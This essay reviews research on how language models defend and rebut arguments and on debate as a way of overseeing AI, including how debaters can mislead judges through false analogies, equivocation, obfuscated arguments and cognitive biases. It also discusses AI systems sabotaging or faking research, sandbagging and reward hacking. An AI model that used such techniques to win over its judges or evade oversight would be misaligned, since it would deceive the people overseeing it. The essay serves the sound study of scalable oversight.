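A fair rebuttal holds one's own arguments to the same standard as the other side's. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) tested whether models could defend their arguments against critical questions. Nine models each gave a verdict on 200 moral dilemmas that have no clearly right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then identified the type of argument behind each verdict and adapted the critical questions for that type to the case. The model answered them, and two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored whether the claims in its answers were believable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. Where possible, the researchers ran this procedure separately on the reasoning a model wrote before its verdict and on the justification it gave afterwards.

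A defence failed if it received the lowest score on any criterion, either for a single answer or as a whole. Overall, 18.2 per cent of the scored defences failed, but the models differed enormously:

| Model | Defences that failed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (justification only) | 1.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% |
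| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% |

Llama's failure rate is partly due to a technical problem, because the model often didn't follow the required answer format and the judges then scored the wrong text. Claude's rate is harder to dismiss. Claude was judging its own defences, but GPT-5.4 failed them for insufficient reasons about as often. Despite the similar rates, the two judges disagreed in 29 per cent of Claude's cases about whether the defence had failed, and people had to settle these.

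When the models failed, they mostly hedged. They contradicted themselves or abandoned their arguments in only 2.1 per cent of defences. Defences with weak reasons used words such as "might" and "perhaps" about one and a half times as often as other defences, though they were not longer. Henselmans and colleagues describe the models as qualifying their claims under pressure without taking them back.

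This kind of hedging may be evasive, or it may be an honest concession. Suppose a supporter of the household argument is asked about retirement and replies that perhaps only states with fast-growing debts are at risk. The argument has improved, but the scoring method detects only that the claim is narrower. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish justified narrowing from evasive narrowing. Training a model to score well on such a test could therefore discourage the concessions that a fair rebuttal needs.

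The study also suggests that a model's stated objection may not always be its real one. For at least one dilemma in five, a model's justification used a different type of argument from its earlier reasoning. Arguments from consequences were more common in the justifications than in the reasoning, perhaps because they are easier to defend briefly. A model might similarly reject an analogy for one reason and give the reader another that sounds better.

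Almost none of this evidence concerns analogies. Argument from analogy was one of 13 types the researchers told the judge to look for, but the judge classified about 70 per cent of the arguments as weighing actions against values. When the researchers tested whether the mix of types changed between reasoning and justification, they left out types with fewer than ten examples. Eight types remained, and the eight they report in detail do not include analogy. The judge therefore probably found fewer than ten arguments from analogy in about 3,200, or less than 0.3 per cent. The failure rates mostly show how well models defend moral choices, which is a related skill.

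### Concessions and hedges

To concede the parts of an argument that survive criticism, a critic has to say exactly what the other side got right. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and language models on the same public controversies. People wrote 1,039 short responses for the *New York Times* and 448 longer ones for *Boston Review*. The models came from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax families. Gemini 3 Flash labelled the role of each paragraph. The roles included a counterclaim, which presents an opposing position, a rebuttal, which defeats one, and a concession, which admits that an opposing concern has force.

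The table shows how often a paragraph of one kind led to another when the models received only the debate question.

| Sequence of paragraphs | *Times*, people | *Times*, models | *Review*, people | *Review*, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concession, then support for the essay's case | 47.1% | 40.6% | 40.8% | 22.8% |
| Concession, then a proposal | 14.6% | 28.5% | 9.3% | 11.7% |
| Rebuttal, then more rebuttal | 21.2% | 10.9% | 32.4% | 52.0% |
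| Rebuttal, then a proposal | 18.2% | 36.1% | 10.5% | 13.8% |

In the short essays, models moved from a concession or rebuttal to a proposal about twice as often as people did. That fits a formula in which the writer acknowledges the other side and then recommends something. But in the longer essays, models continued a rebuttal over several paragraphs more often than people did, so the formula may partly reflect the word limit. The percentages measure what follows a concession, not how common or accurate concessions are.

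The models also took weaker positions. In debates with two clear sides, 76.1 per cent of the human essays took a strong stance, compared with 63.4 per cent of the models' essays. When the question was whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models conceded the need for basic hygiene and recommended moderation. The human writers made this point too, but also discussed advertising, cultural differences and religious ritual. Kim and colleagues found that models tended to support their essays with general, hedged claims, while people more often used specific cases.

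Readers can easily mistake a weak stance for fairness. The sentence "There are valid points on both sides of the household argument" doesn't identify any of those points, so nobody can check whether they are valid. The fair rebuttal above takes a firm position on whether yearly deficits alone lead to bankruptcy, but concedes two specific points about interest and lenders. The human essays are not a standard of fairness, because the newspaper and the magazine had invited the essayists to argue for a view.

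### The same standard for both sides

AI companies' own tests of political balance come closest to checking the last requirement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a model pairs of prompts that take opposite sides of one issue. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of arguing that the Affordable Care Act, an American health-insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and then that it weakens healthcare. Graders check whether the two answers are equally detailed and engaged, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refuses to answer.

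Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness on Anthropic's test in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025), while Grok 4 scored 96 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94 per cent, GPT-5 89 per cent and Llama 4 66 per cent. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In May, it found Claude Opus 4.8 substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. In June, it said Claude Sonnet 5's results on bias were similar to those of its earlier models.

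These scores depend on the grader and on how bias is defined. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs of answers that Claude marked as uneven and GPT-5 did not. Claude seemed to give more weight to whether the two answers were equal in substance and presentation. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes the company as acknowledging that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

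Using these scores to judge rebuttals has a more basic problem. A critic who applies the same standard to a good analogy and a bad one will reach different verdicts, and a test that rewards equally strong answers for both sides would count this against the critic. It could also give full marks to a model that wrote two equally detailed straw men. Acknowledging the other side is a better sign of fairness, but eWeek describes graders looking for words such as "however" and "although", which a model can write without conceding anything. Henselmans and colleagues found that such words were more common in defences that dealt well with the questioning as a whole, but also slightly more common where the individual answers gave weak reasons.

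A better test would have a model rebut matched analogies, such as the household argument and, separately, the argument that a state can borrow every year because growing companies do. Both fail because the things compared differ in ways that matter, so a fair critic should reject both and concede about as much to each. A second pair, one sound and one flawed, would catch a model that rejected every analogy or split its verdicts evenly regardless of merit.

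### How often do models attack straw men?

No one appears to have directly measured how often language models attack a straw man when they write a rebuttal. The nearest evidence comes from Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), whose paper *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* examines the phrase "rather than" in research papers on language technology. Writers use the phrase to reject an alternative, sometimes one that nobody would have defended.

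The phrase appeared about seven times as often in 2026 papers as in 2019 papers. When GPT-6 Sol wrote papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones, it used the phrase in every paper, about twice per thousand words. Four people coded 121 uses from the 2026 papers, marking the rejected alternative as a straw man if no competent researcher would seriously adopt or defend it. They found straw men more often among the uses that had annoyed an earlier reader. Zamaraeva and colleagues deliberately included many annoying uses, so their sample can't show how common straw men are. The papers were not rebuttals, and nobody knows how much of each one a model wrote.

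Zamaraeva and colleagues found that people and models rating answers tended to prefer those that contained the phrase, and that telling a model to be honest made it use the phrase more. They conjecture that the habit is a side effect of training models on such preferences. Rejecting a bad alternative makes a single answer look careful, and a rater who sees one answer at a time doesn't notice the repetition. If the same happens with rebuttals, training could reward models for rebutting positions that nobody holds, but no one has tested this.

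The coders found straw men hard to identify, and they would be harder to identify in political arguments. Whether a rebuttal attacks a straw man depends on whose argument it answers. Some people do think that governments should never borrow, and the first rebuttal above would treat them fairly on that point. Fortune reports that Anthropic instructs Claude to be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a view so well that its supporters would accept the description as one of their own. Researchers could use that test to measure straw men in rebuttals. They would collect analogies from people who believe them, have models rebut the analogies, and ask each person whether the rebuttal's first few sentences state what they meant. They should show each person only those sentences, because some people would reject an accurate summary if they disliked the rest of the rebuttal.

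## Why debate between AI systems needs false analogies exposed

A poor rebuttal usually misleads only its readers, but it could do more damage in debate-based oversight, a proposed way of supervising AI systems in which two systems argue for opposing answers before a less capable judge. The judge's verdicts are used to train the systems, so a judge who is persuaded by false analogies would teach the systems to use them.

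### How the debate game works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method for questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. The simplest version has five steps:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
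5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training makes each system better at winning.

Neither system is assigned to defend a false answer, so both may give the same one. The judge is most useful when they disagree. In one of the proposal's examples, two systems named Alice and Bob are asked where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate has narrowed to how long a passport takes, so you don't have to compare everything about the two places. A debater can win by exposing one flaw, even if the opponent made several good points.

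The method depends on the assumption that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honesty is the best strategy, and training should make the systems honest. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the assumption holds in a given setting, and they support it partly with an analogy. A novice at the board game Go can't tell whether a move by a strong program is good, but can watch two strong programs finish the game and count the score. But the rules of Go determine who won, while a debate has no score apart from the judge's opinion. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and that training a system to be convincing sounds dangerous.

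### A bridge and its model

An invented debate shows how an analogy strains the assumption. An AI system has designed a suspension footbridge, and the question is whether it is strong enough to build. Bob says no. Alice says yes, and argues:

> Engineers built an exact one-twentieth scale model of the bridge from the same steel. The model held fifteen times its own weight before the cables broke. The bridge is the same structure, only larger, so it will also hold fifteen times its own weight, which is more than any crowd could weigh.

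Alice's claims about the model are true, but the bridge would collapse before anyone stepped onto it. A judge who knows no engineering would probably not see why.

The argument is short, but explaining its flaw takes longer. Its familiar case also makes it more convincing, since anyone can picture a small model holding up a heavy load. Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley found something similar in *Do Analogies in Geoscience Textbooks Inflate Judgments of Understanding?* (2025), in which 61 students read short statements about geology. Some versions included a brief comparison, such as magma rising as oil rises above vinegar. Students who saw the comparisons rated their likely understanding at 3.45 out of 5, against 2.96 for the others.

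In a second experiment, the same comparisons appeared in texts of about a thousand words and raised neither confidence nor test scores. In *Like a coin spinning in the air*, 1,167 people read a news article about a quantum computer, and they felt they understood less when the article explained the physics, with or without a metaphor. So analogies do not always inflate confidence. The short statements in the first experiment are the most like those in a debate, but all these studies measured whether people felt they understood something, not whether they accepted an argument.

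Bob's greatest difficulty is that Alice never states her key premise, that a larger copy of a structure can hold as many times its own weight as the original. Bob has to find a flaw, but every fact Alice offers is correct. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe this problem, which they saw in tests with human debaters and call "misleading implications." Each claim is correct, but together the claims suggest something false, and the opponent has to choose one of them to dispute. Their solution was to add a question to every round about which answer is better given the claims made so far. Bob could use that question to dispute the step from the model to the bridge.

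### Turning the analogy into a checkable claim

Bob should first state the missing premise as a general principle: if a structure can hold fifteen times its own weight, so can an exact enlargement in the same material. Barnes and Christiano's rules would let him ask a saved copy of Alice, which doesn't know how the debate continued, whether it accepts the principle. If it does, Bob has a false statement to attack. If it rejects the principle, the test of the scale model no longer supports Alice's answer.

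Bob then names the difference that matters, which is that a larger bridge gains weight faster than its cables gain strength. A cable's strength depends on the area of its cross-section, while the weight of the bridge depends on its volume. The bridge is 20 times the size of the model in every direction, so its cables are 20 × 20 = 400 times as strong, but it weighs 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 times as much. If the model weighs w, its cables held 16w, which is the model itself plus fifteen times its weight. The cables of the bridge can hold

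400 × 16w = 6,400w,

but the bridge weighs 8,000w.

The judge can check this without studying engineering. A cube of sugar lumps two lumps wide contains eight lumps, but a slice through it contains only four. Four identical cables hold four times as much as one. Alice must now dispute one of these simple facts or give up the argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the same kind of narrowing in software. A dispute about a large change to a program comes down to which version of a library is installed, and the judge can look that up.

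### Should debaters be allowed to use analogies?

The best argument for banning analogies from debates is that an analogy can make people more confident without making them more accurate, which is what a dishonest debater wants. In *Unlocking Scientific Concepts* (Shao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), 44 Chinese high-school students received textbook explanations of four concepts they hadn't yet studied, and half also received analogies written by GPT-4o. The analogy for wave-particle duality raised students' confidence but did not significantly improve their answers. An incorrect analogy for nuclear fission and fusion did not raise accuracy on any of the five related questions, although some students noticed the mistake.

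Even a correct analogy could mislead. On one question about the immune response, students who had the analogy scored 27 percentage points lower, apparently because the analogy didn't say which cells recognise foreign substances. Two of the four students interviewed who had been given analogies said they read the analogy first and didn't go back to the textbook if the answer seemed clear.

The best argument against a ban is that an honest debater may need analogies more than a dishonest one does. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts rely on concepts and intuitions built up over years, so they are often right to be confident in an answer they can't prove to a layperson in a reasonable number of simple steps. An analogy can quickly give the judge some grasp of those concepts. In the same study by Shao and colleagues, students with analogies answered the biology questions significantly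 better overall, and they said the analogies helped them follow long explanations. Bob's sugar lumps are an analogy too, so a ban would stop him from using them. It would also exclude evidence from precedents, animal tests and scale models, even though engineers can use scale models safely if they correct for size.

A better rule would let debaters use analogies but require them to state the principle that justifies applying the conclusion from one case to the other. Writers seldom do this unprompted. Griffin and colleagues cite a review of 874 analogies in geology teaching materials, 81 per cent of which did not explain how the two things correspond. A drawback of the rule is that some good analogies rest on a principle that nobody can state exactly, as Govier observed. In those cases, the debater could at least list the features the argument depends on, so that the opponent has something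 definite to dispute.

### How often would a judge be fooled?

A small model shows what matters most. It is purely illustrative, and nobody has measured its numbers. Let p be the probability that the opponent exposes the relevant difference in a false analogy. Let q₁ be the probability that the judge rejects the analogy when the opponent does so, and q₀ the probability when the opponent doesn't. The judge then rejects a false analogy with probability

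p·q₁ + (1 − p)·q₀.

With p = 0.9, q₁ = 0.8 and q₀ = 0.3, this is 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75, so one false analogy in four succeeds. The table changes one value at a time.

| Case | p | q₁ | q₀ | False analogies rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 75% |
| Opponent finds the difference half the time | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 55% |
| Judge is often unmoved by a good objection | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 48% |
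| Judge is better at spotting flaws alone | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 78% |

From the starting values, raising q₁ by 10 percentage points increases the share of false analogies the judge rejects by 9 points. The same increase in p adds 5 points, and in q₀ only 1. A judge who recognises a good objection therefore helps most when the opponent is strong, but the judge's ability to spot the difference without help matters more when the opponent usually misses it.

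A judge who rejected every analogy would score perfectly on this measure, so the model must also include good analogies. An opponent rewarded only for winning has a reason to attack those too, by presenting a harmless difference as a fatal one. Suppose the opponent attacks 90 per cent of good analogies this way, and the judge rejects 10 per cent of those not attacked. The next table shows how often the judge reaches the right verdict at different success rates for the unfair attacks. False analogies keep the starting values above.

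| Unfair attacks that succeed | Right verdicts if half the analogies are false | Right verdicts if one in five is false |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78% | 80% |
| 40% | 69% | 65% |
| 60% | 60% | 51% |
| 80% | 51% | 37% |
| No opponent at all | 60% | 78% |

If half the analogies are false, the opponent makes the verdicts worse once unfair attacks succeed more than 60 per cent of the time. If only one in five is false, that threshold drops to about 23 per cent. Debate therefore needs a judge who can tell relevant differences from irrelevant ones, and systems that don't benefit from unfair attacks. The danger is realistic, since Kenton, Janzer and colleagues had to limit the length of critiques to stop the critic from exploiting the judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026).

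The model is probably too optimistic for two reasons. It assumes that p and q₁ are independent, but a difference that is hard to find is often hard to explain as well. It also assumes that debaters pick false analogies at random. If a judge rejects one kind 90 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, the judge will reject 75 per cent of an equal mix, but a system trained to win would learn to use the second kind.

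### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob could refute Alice because he knew what was wrong with her argument. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that dishonest debaters could often construct such arguments. They had no solution to this problem.

A very large number that is not prime illustrates the problem. A quick test can prove that the number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that no factor lies below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to locate a factor to say which, and no publicly known method can do that in a practical time for numbers of this size. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each range into smaller ones, and almost every small range the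 judge checks will contain no factor.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool anyone in practice, because a judge could learn that factoring is harder than testing. But they found arguments with the same weakness for all the physics questions they studied. These arguments had many steps, and a mistake in any of them could invalidate the conclusion. Honest arguments can be just as long and fragile. In both cases, the judge sees one debater say the steps are probably all sound and the other say there is probably a mistake somewhere.

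The problem matters for *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. This one concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The sketch assumes that the debate rules prevent obfuscated arguments from winning, that the system doesn't hold back good strategies during training, and that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough. Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not yet strong.

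For the first assumption, they relied on rules that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published soon afterwards. Alice splits a claim into smaller ones, Bob gives each a probability, and Alice has to show that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. If neither can find the flaw, Bob wins. The drawback is that Alice also loses with correct arguments whose conclusion could change if the probabilities of the smaller claims changed slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later corrected an error in their main theorem caused by how they had defined this condition.

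Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, simplify the rules. Bob either picks one of the smaller claims to dispute or shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers on a subject support a conclusion, when in fact fewer than half do. At least a sixth of all the papers must then be wrongly counted as support, so if Bob checks one of Alice's supporting papers at random, the chance of finding a false one is at least

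(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

If Alice claims the support of only 50 papers out of 99, Bob can object that a single error would reverse the majority. Li and colleagues also prove that no rules can do fundamentally better for this class of problems without an assumption about how human judgement works. Long, fragile arguments therefore remain a problem for debate even when they are true.

A false analogy is usually much easier to expose than an obfuscated argument. Once Alice has stated the missing premise, the argument about the bridge has three main steps: the model held fifteen times its weight, the bridge is an exact enlargement, and an enlargement can also hold fifteen times its weight. Picking a step at random would find the false one a third of the time, compared with one time in a thousand for an argument with a thousand steps and one mistake. Bob can simply state the flaw in a sentence. Preventing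 obfuscated arguments would therefore not be enough to stop false analogies. They mainly threaten the sketch's assumption about human judgement, because a judge may hear the right objection and still prefer the vivid comparison. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors by judges to cancel out during training, but a general tendency to be persuaded by analogies would not.

An analogy can also mislead by using one word in two senses. Alice could truthfully say that the bridge is "stronger" than its model, meaning it holds more in total, and later use the word to mean it holds more for its weight. Buhl and colleagues warn that a judge who sees only one small part of a debate could miss such a change. Cross-examination should catch it, but the rules their sketch relies on do not include cross-examination.

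Some false analogies are as hard to expose as obfuscated arguments. A drug that works in rats may fail in people because of a biological difference that neither debater knows about. Bob can then say only that such a difference may exist, which is true of every animal study, including those whose results hold in people. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each piece of uncertain evidence. Bob could then argue that Alice is overconfident, for instance by showing how often drugs that work in rats fail in people, without knowing why this one would fail.

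## What happens when judges hear misleading arguments

How often a debate exposes a false analogy depends partly on the judge. Researchers have tested judges mostly on other misleading arguments, such as fallacies in general, confident falsehoods and one-sided lists of reasons. Some judges were people and others were language models, which are cheaper to test and might do the judging if companies automated the training.

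### Models under repeated pressure

*Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fallacious arguments could persuade a model to abandon a correct answer. Its benchmark, LoFa, has 1,952 factual questions, each with a false answer and arguments for it that use ten different fallacies. One question is which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. The correct answer is oxygen, but an argument for silicon generalises from sand, which is mostly silicon dioxide, to the whole crust.

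The model first answers the question unaided. If it is right, it then hears the false answer without any supporting argument, and the researchers drop the question if the model accepts it. Otherwise the model faces up to three rounds of fallacious argument and answers again after each. If V is the set of questions that survive both checks, then

resistance after k rounds = (questions in V without a wrong answer after k rounds) / (all questions in V).

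The measure counts "unsure" as resisting, and it leaves out the questions on which a model is easiest to fool, where the bare claim is enough to make it abandon its answer. Suppose a model answers 80 questions correctly, abandons 10 of those answers when shown the bare claim, and abandons another 14 when shown the arguments. Its resistance is 56/70, or 80 per cent, although it abandoned 24 of its 80 correct answers.

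The table shows resistance after three rounds. Its figures are averages recalculated from the study's results for four sets of questions, because the printed averages contain a few errors.

| Model | All ten fallacies | Equivocation | Straw man | Appeal to authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 62% | 26% | 44% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 70% | 20% | 45% | 72% |
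| Llama 3.1 (405 billion) | 77% | 29% | 57% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 56% | 59% | 40% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 80% | 78% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 87% | 85% | 80% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that resistance consistently improves with model size. That is true of Llama's overall averages, but not of its results on equivocation, the use of one word in two senses. There, the middle model did worse than the smallest, and the largest was still swayed about seven times in ten. Alice could use the same fallacy with the word "stronger" in the bridge debate.

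The ten fallacies do not include false analogy, and all six models are old. The arguments also combine bad reasoning with invented evidence, so a model that changed its answer may have reasoned correctly from false facts. A comparison with valid arguments from the same invented facts would show how much the fallacies themselves contributed to the changed answers. Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 per cent on one set of questions, but slightly lowered its resistance to appeals to authority.

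### When nobody answers back

Many disputes, unlike LoFa's questions, have no right answer. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) tested five open models on 30 contested questions about history, politics and religion, with and without a short list of arguments for one side. Each argument was a single sentence with no rhetorical devices.

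When asked for a direct yes or no, gpt-oss-120b gave the answer the arguments supported on 13 per cent of the questions without the list of arguments and on 60 per cent after reading the list as a paragraph. Llama 3.3 70B went from 10 to 43 per cent. Replacing the list with arguments about a different question eliminated Llama's shift, so the model was responding to the content of the arguments. Moving towards the only reasons available is not necessarily a mistake, but a judge who does this depends heavily on an opponent to supply the missing ones.

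A judge that hears both sides may still choose the wrong one if neither side can reply. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had one model explain a correct answer neutrally while another defended a falsehood with great confidence. A third model then judged the two answers without hearing any rebuttals. The five models tested were small, and each played all three roles. As judges, they sometimes chose the falsehood with high confidence. These mistakes were rarest when the answers were about 90 to 120 words long. But only the dishonest side was told to be persuasive, so the result doesn't show how a judge would treat two equally forceful speakers.

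Model judges respond to the substance of an argument as well as its style. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes legal contests between two model advocates, only one of which received the arguments from the original case. The better-informed advocate won more often in all eight trials. When the researchers combined the results for each advocate model, the advantage was statistically significant for GPT-4o but not for the newer GPT-5.1, which may have needed less help.

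### People and manipulated debates

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University tested how easily a debater can sway people. Language models debated four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers produced 68 debates, and 369 people each read one and chose a suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used a device meant to exploit a weakness in human judgement. That side was accusing the real culprit in half of these debates.

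Let a be the share of people who choose a side when it uses the device, and b the share who choose it when its opponent does. The shift towards the manipulated side is then

shift = (a − b)/2.

Across all the devices, the shift was 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise win half its debates would win about 59% when it used a device and 41% when its opponent did.

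| Device | Shift (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring (relying too much on early information) | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Technical jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

None of the four shifts is statistically significant on its own, because only a fraction of the participants saw each device. The data are compatible with fallacies having no effect, or a larger effect than any device's estimate in the table. One of the seven kinds of fallacy in the study was moral equivalence, which treats wrongs of very different gravity as comparable. It is closely related to false analogy, but the study has no separate result for it.

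Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for their effect on models. Six language models judged each manipulated debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. They regenerated each rejected debate until it passed. An ordinary fallacy might therefore affect people less than these results suggest. Still, the selection resembles training, which would also keep the arguments that persuade the judge.

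The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the others. Recognising manipulation may protect people from it, but the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so people who had already rejected a side may have been quicker to call it biased.

The study also reports a large effect of speaking order. People were right 63 per cent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. However, the honest side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the first two stories may simply have been easier. Based on these two figures, participants were probably right about half the time overall, which is what guessing would produce. No group judged the stories without a debate, so the study can't show whether the debates helped.

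### Emotional wording

A fallacy can become harder to recognise without becoming much more convincing. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn 200 fallacious arguments into 800 versions that were more emotional but mostly kept the original reasoning. Readers labelled about 91 per cent of the originals and 86 per cent of the emotional versions as fallacious. Their F1 score for naming the right fallacy fell from 0.56 to about 0.48. Yet they rated the emotional versions only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing on average.

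The study covers five common fallacies but not false analogy. It also contains no sound arguments, so the drop from 91 to 86 per cent could mean that readers became less perceptive or less willing to call anything a fallacy. The drop in naming scores is better evidence that the wording got in the way. Readers who reported feeling fear or sadness scored especially low, at 0.28 and 0.34, while those who reported enjoyment scored 0.53. But the researchers didn't control which emotion each reader felt, so these differences may come from the arguments or the readers rather than the emotions.

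### Who changes their mind after a debate?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, measured judges' beliefs before and after a debate. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, some judges took part in a consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The adviser is assigned the wrong answer half the time.

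The study involved 507 people in five experiments, but the main result comes from a much smaller group. The reported percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 people answering correctly before the debate and 53 after it. The table also includes model judges that received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.30% | 57.61% |
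| People, consultancy | 51.25% | 48.75% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.93% | 95.96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.84% | 91.33% |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.36% | 84.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.26% | 78.95% |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The people in the debate group improved by a statistically significant amount. It is less clear that debate works better than consultancy, because the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve. It finished nine points ahead, but that difference could easily arise by chance between groups of this size.

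The title's contrast between people and models also needs some qualification. The larger models probably knew most of the facts from their training, so they had little room to improve. Claude Sonnet 4 was right much more often than the people were, even after a debate that lowered its score. Among the models in the table, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly and only Gemma got significantly worse, by a large margin. Gemma was also by far the smallest, so its result is the clearest evidence that using a weak model as a judge is risky.

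Carro and colleagues then instructed models to start from either a true or a false general belief about each topic. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent and GPT-4o's from 54 to 61 per cent. But when Claude Sonnet 4 started from a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13 to 8 per cent, so the debates seem to have strengthened the error. The instructions told the models to argue from the assigned perspective but change their minds if they heard good enough reasons. A model might resolve that conflict by staying in character.

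### Debaters who don't believe their own side

Researchers usually assign the debaters their answers, so a debater defending the false one may sincerely believe it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) examined debaters' beliefs in an earlier study by the same group, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*. They asked four models for their views on moral dilemmas and other contested questions and kept the 145 on which every model gave consistent answers. The models then debated these questions, sometimes arguing against their own views, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

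All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. The researchers take this as support for the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but the judge's own views could explain it more simply. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same answer to a question 84.5 per cent of the time, regardless of who defended it or how they argued. If the judge shared most of the debaters' moral views, a model arguing for its own view was usually defending an answer the judge already favoured.

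However, when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments without knowing the debaters' views, it rated those that went against the debater's own beliefs as clearer and more relevant. The models also tended to choose the side that suited a judge's supposed personality, even when it conflicted with their own view. Both results count against the hope that a debater's insincerity will show in its arguments. But because none of the questions has an agreed right answer, the experiment can't show whether any of this led a judge away from the truth.

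When the debaters took turns, the judge tended to favour whoever spoke second. Liu and colleagues' participants, by contrast, seemed to favour the first speaker. The studies differ in their judges, questions and formats, but together they are a good reason to run every debate in both orders.

### Where debate has helped

The strongest early result in favour of debate came from questions about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters had read the story and could show the judge short quotations, which the system verified. Judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

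The researchers attributed 46 per cent of the mistaken verdicts in debates to the honest debater missing an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33 per cent, the judge ended the debate after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so neither debater could answer the judge's final reasoning. Better debaters and more patient judges could prevent many of these errors. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was no better than consultancy. The researchers thought this might be because the model had limited skill at arguing and deceiving.

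In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges who could not see the text being debated, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the verdicts. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, then tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But when the judge could see the same material as the debaters, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate helped, though less than giving the judge the text.

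In the same study, when models could choose which answer to defend and chose a wrong one, judges rejected it much more often in a debate than in a consultancy. The opponent seems to have helped judges catch the mistake.

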